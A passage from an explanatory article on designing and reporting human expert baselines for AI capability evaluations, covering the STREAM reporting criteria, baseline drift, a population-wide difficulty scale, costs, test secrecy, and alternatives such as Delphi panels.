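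The developer's own report has to include all of this, even if someone else tested the experts. Developers can leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body that confirms the relevant facts. *STREAM* also gives full credit for stating which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test.

Reports from spring 2025 fell well short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that the best-documented test in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, while the best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23. Google DeepMind had also left out the human scores. When the paper added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on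 the others. But the virology comparison again gave the model the easier format and the experts the harder one.

*STREAM* grades only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could earn full marks for a weak baseline, such as three badly paid experts from the wrong field, as long as it described that baseline accurately.

### Keeping the baseline current

A fixed baseline becomes harder to interpret as experts, tools and tasks change, which was a central complaint in the ForecastBench dispute. If new experts are tested only on new tasks, a higher score could mean better experts or easier tasks. Giving them some of the old tasks as well distinguishes these explanations.

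Suppose the first group of experts averaged 58 on ten tasks. Two years later, a second group averages 61 on the same ten and 66 on a new set. The new set is about five points easier, so the first group would probably have averaged about 63 on it. An AI system that scores 65 on the new set is slightly ahead of the first group and slightly behind the second.

These links are imprecise when the groups are small. With 12 people in each group and the standard deviations used earlier, the three-point gap between the groups has a standard error of about 7, so it doesn't show that experts have improved. The old tasks must also have stayed secret, or the newer group may have seen the answers.

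Changes in grading can also look like progress. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which an AI grader decided whether each possible error was real. Changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labeled. If evaluators also keep the experts' original answers, a new grader can score those answers and the AI's together.

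### Could everyone in the world be the baseline?

The world-population scale that Romero and colleagues propose doesn't depend on which experts an evaluator recruits. It sets a task's level with a logarithm:

level = −log(share of people who succeed)

With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 100,000 can do is at level 5. A language model estimates the share of people who can do a task. It receives the task, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and predicts how a randomly chosen person would do, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

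The main assumption is that language models know enough about people to make this adjustment. To check it, Romero and colleagues gave models one subgroup's results and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The subgroup's unadjusted rate was off by about 7 points.

The method did worse on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. Its estimates were off by 12 to 16 points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the adjustment lowered the correlation. Estimating results for the whole world should be even harder, because most people differ more from the sample's members than those members differ from one another.

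Small errors also matter much more for tasks that few people can do. An error of three percentage points is minor if half the world can do a task, but if only 0.1% can, it would move the task from level 3 to about level 1.5. Much of the human data comes from school and reasoning tests, so there is little direct evidence for the expert end of the scale.

Levels may also mean different things for different abilities. Romero and colleagues used existing difficulty ratings to estimate how much rarer success became with each level. It became about 32 times rarer for tasks that involve a large volume of material and 5 times rarer for knowledge, but hardly any rarer for comprehension, so they calculate a separate base for each ability. The scale may eventually suit claims about general ability, but a laboratory still needs to test virologists if it wants to compare a model with them.

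### What does a good baseline cost?

TasteVal's 24 human attempts cost about $219,000 in total, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took 30 hours to design. At those prices, few evaluators could afford the 77 experts in the equivalence example. A smaller baseline is still useful if its margin of error is reported accurately, especially when the AI system performs far above or below it.

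Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. TasteVal's makers withhold all eight tasks but published the instructions for one they didn't use. Alternatively, an independent body could hold the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see.

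Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that even a sealed test stops being independent once developers use its results to revise their system, and that rotating the cases doesn't prevent this by itself. Evaluators can keep one set of tasks to guide development and save another for the final comparison with experts.

### When should evaluators drop the human baseline?

Some tasks have no usable human baseline. Evaluators can't expect hired mathematicians to solve a famous open problem during a study, and they can't ask chemists to make a banned weapon. *STREAM* accepts a missing baseline if the developer explains why testing people was infeasible or would be uninformative, for example because earlier models were already far above expert level. The developer must then give readers another way to interpret the score.

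Mathematics has a simple alternative to an expert baseline, because a proof can be checked whether or not any human could have found it. For dangerous abilities, *STREAM* suggests asking a panel of experts which scores would worry them. In a Delphi process, the experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The result is still an opinion, but the experts only have to judge how dangerous a given score would be and don't have to do the task themselves.

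Comparing a new model with an older one is cheaper than using an expert baseline, but *STREAM* warns of "ratcheting". If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, risk can grow a little with every release until it is far above what anyone would have accepted at the start.

A fixed standard is also better when expert performance isn't good enough. An AI system that missed 30% of cancers would match the radiologists tested during their normal work, but a hospital might reasonably want a lower miss rate. Someone still has to set that limit, and experts can help, but it wouldn't rise just because a weaker group of radiologists took the next test.
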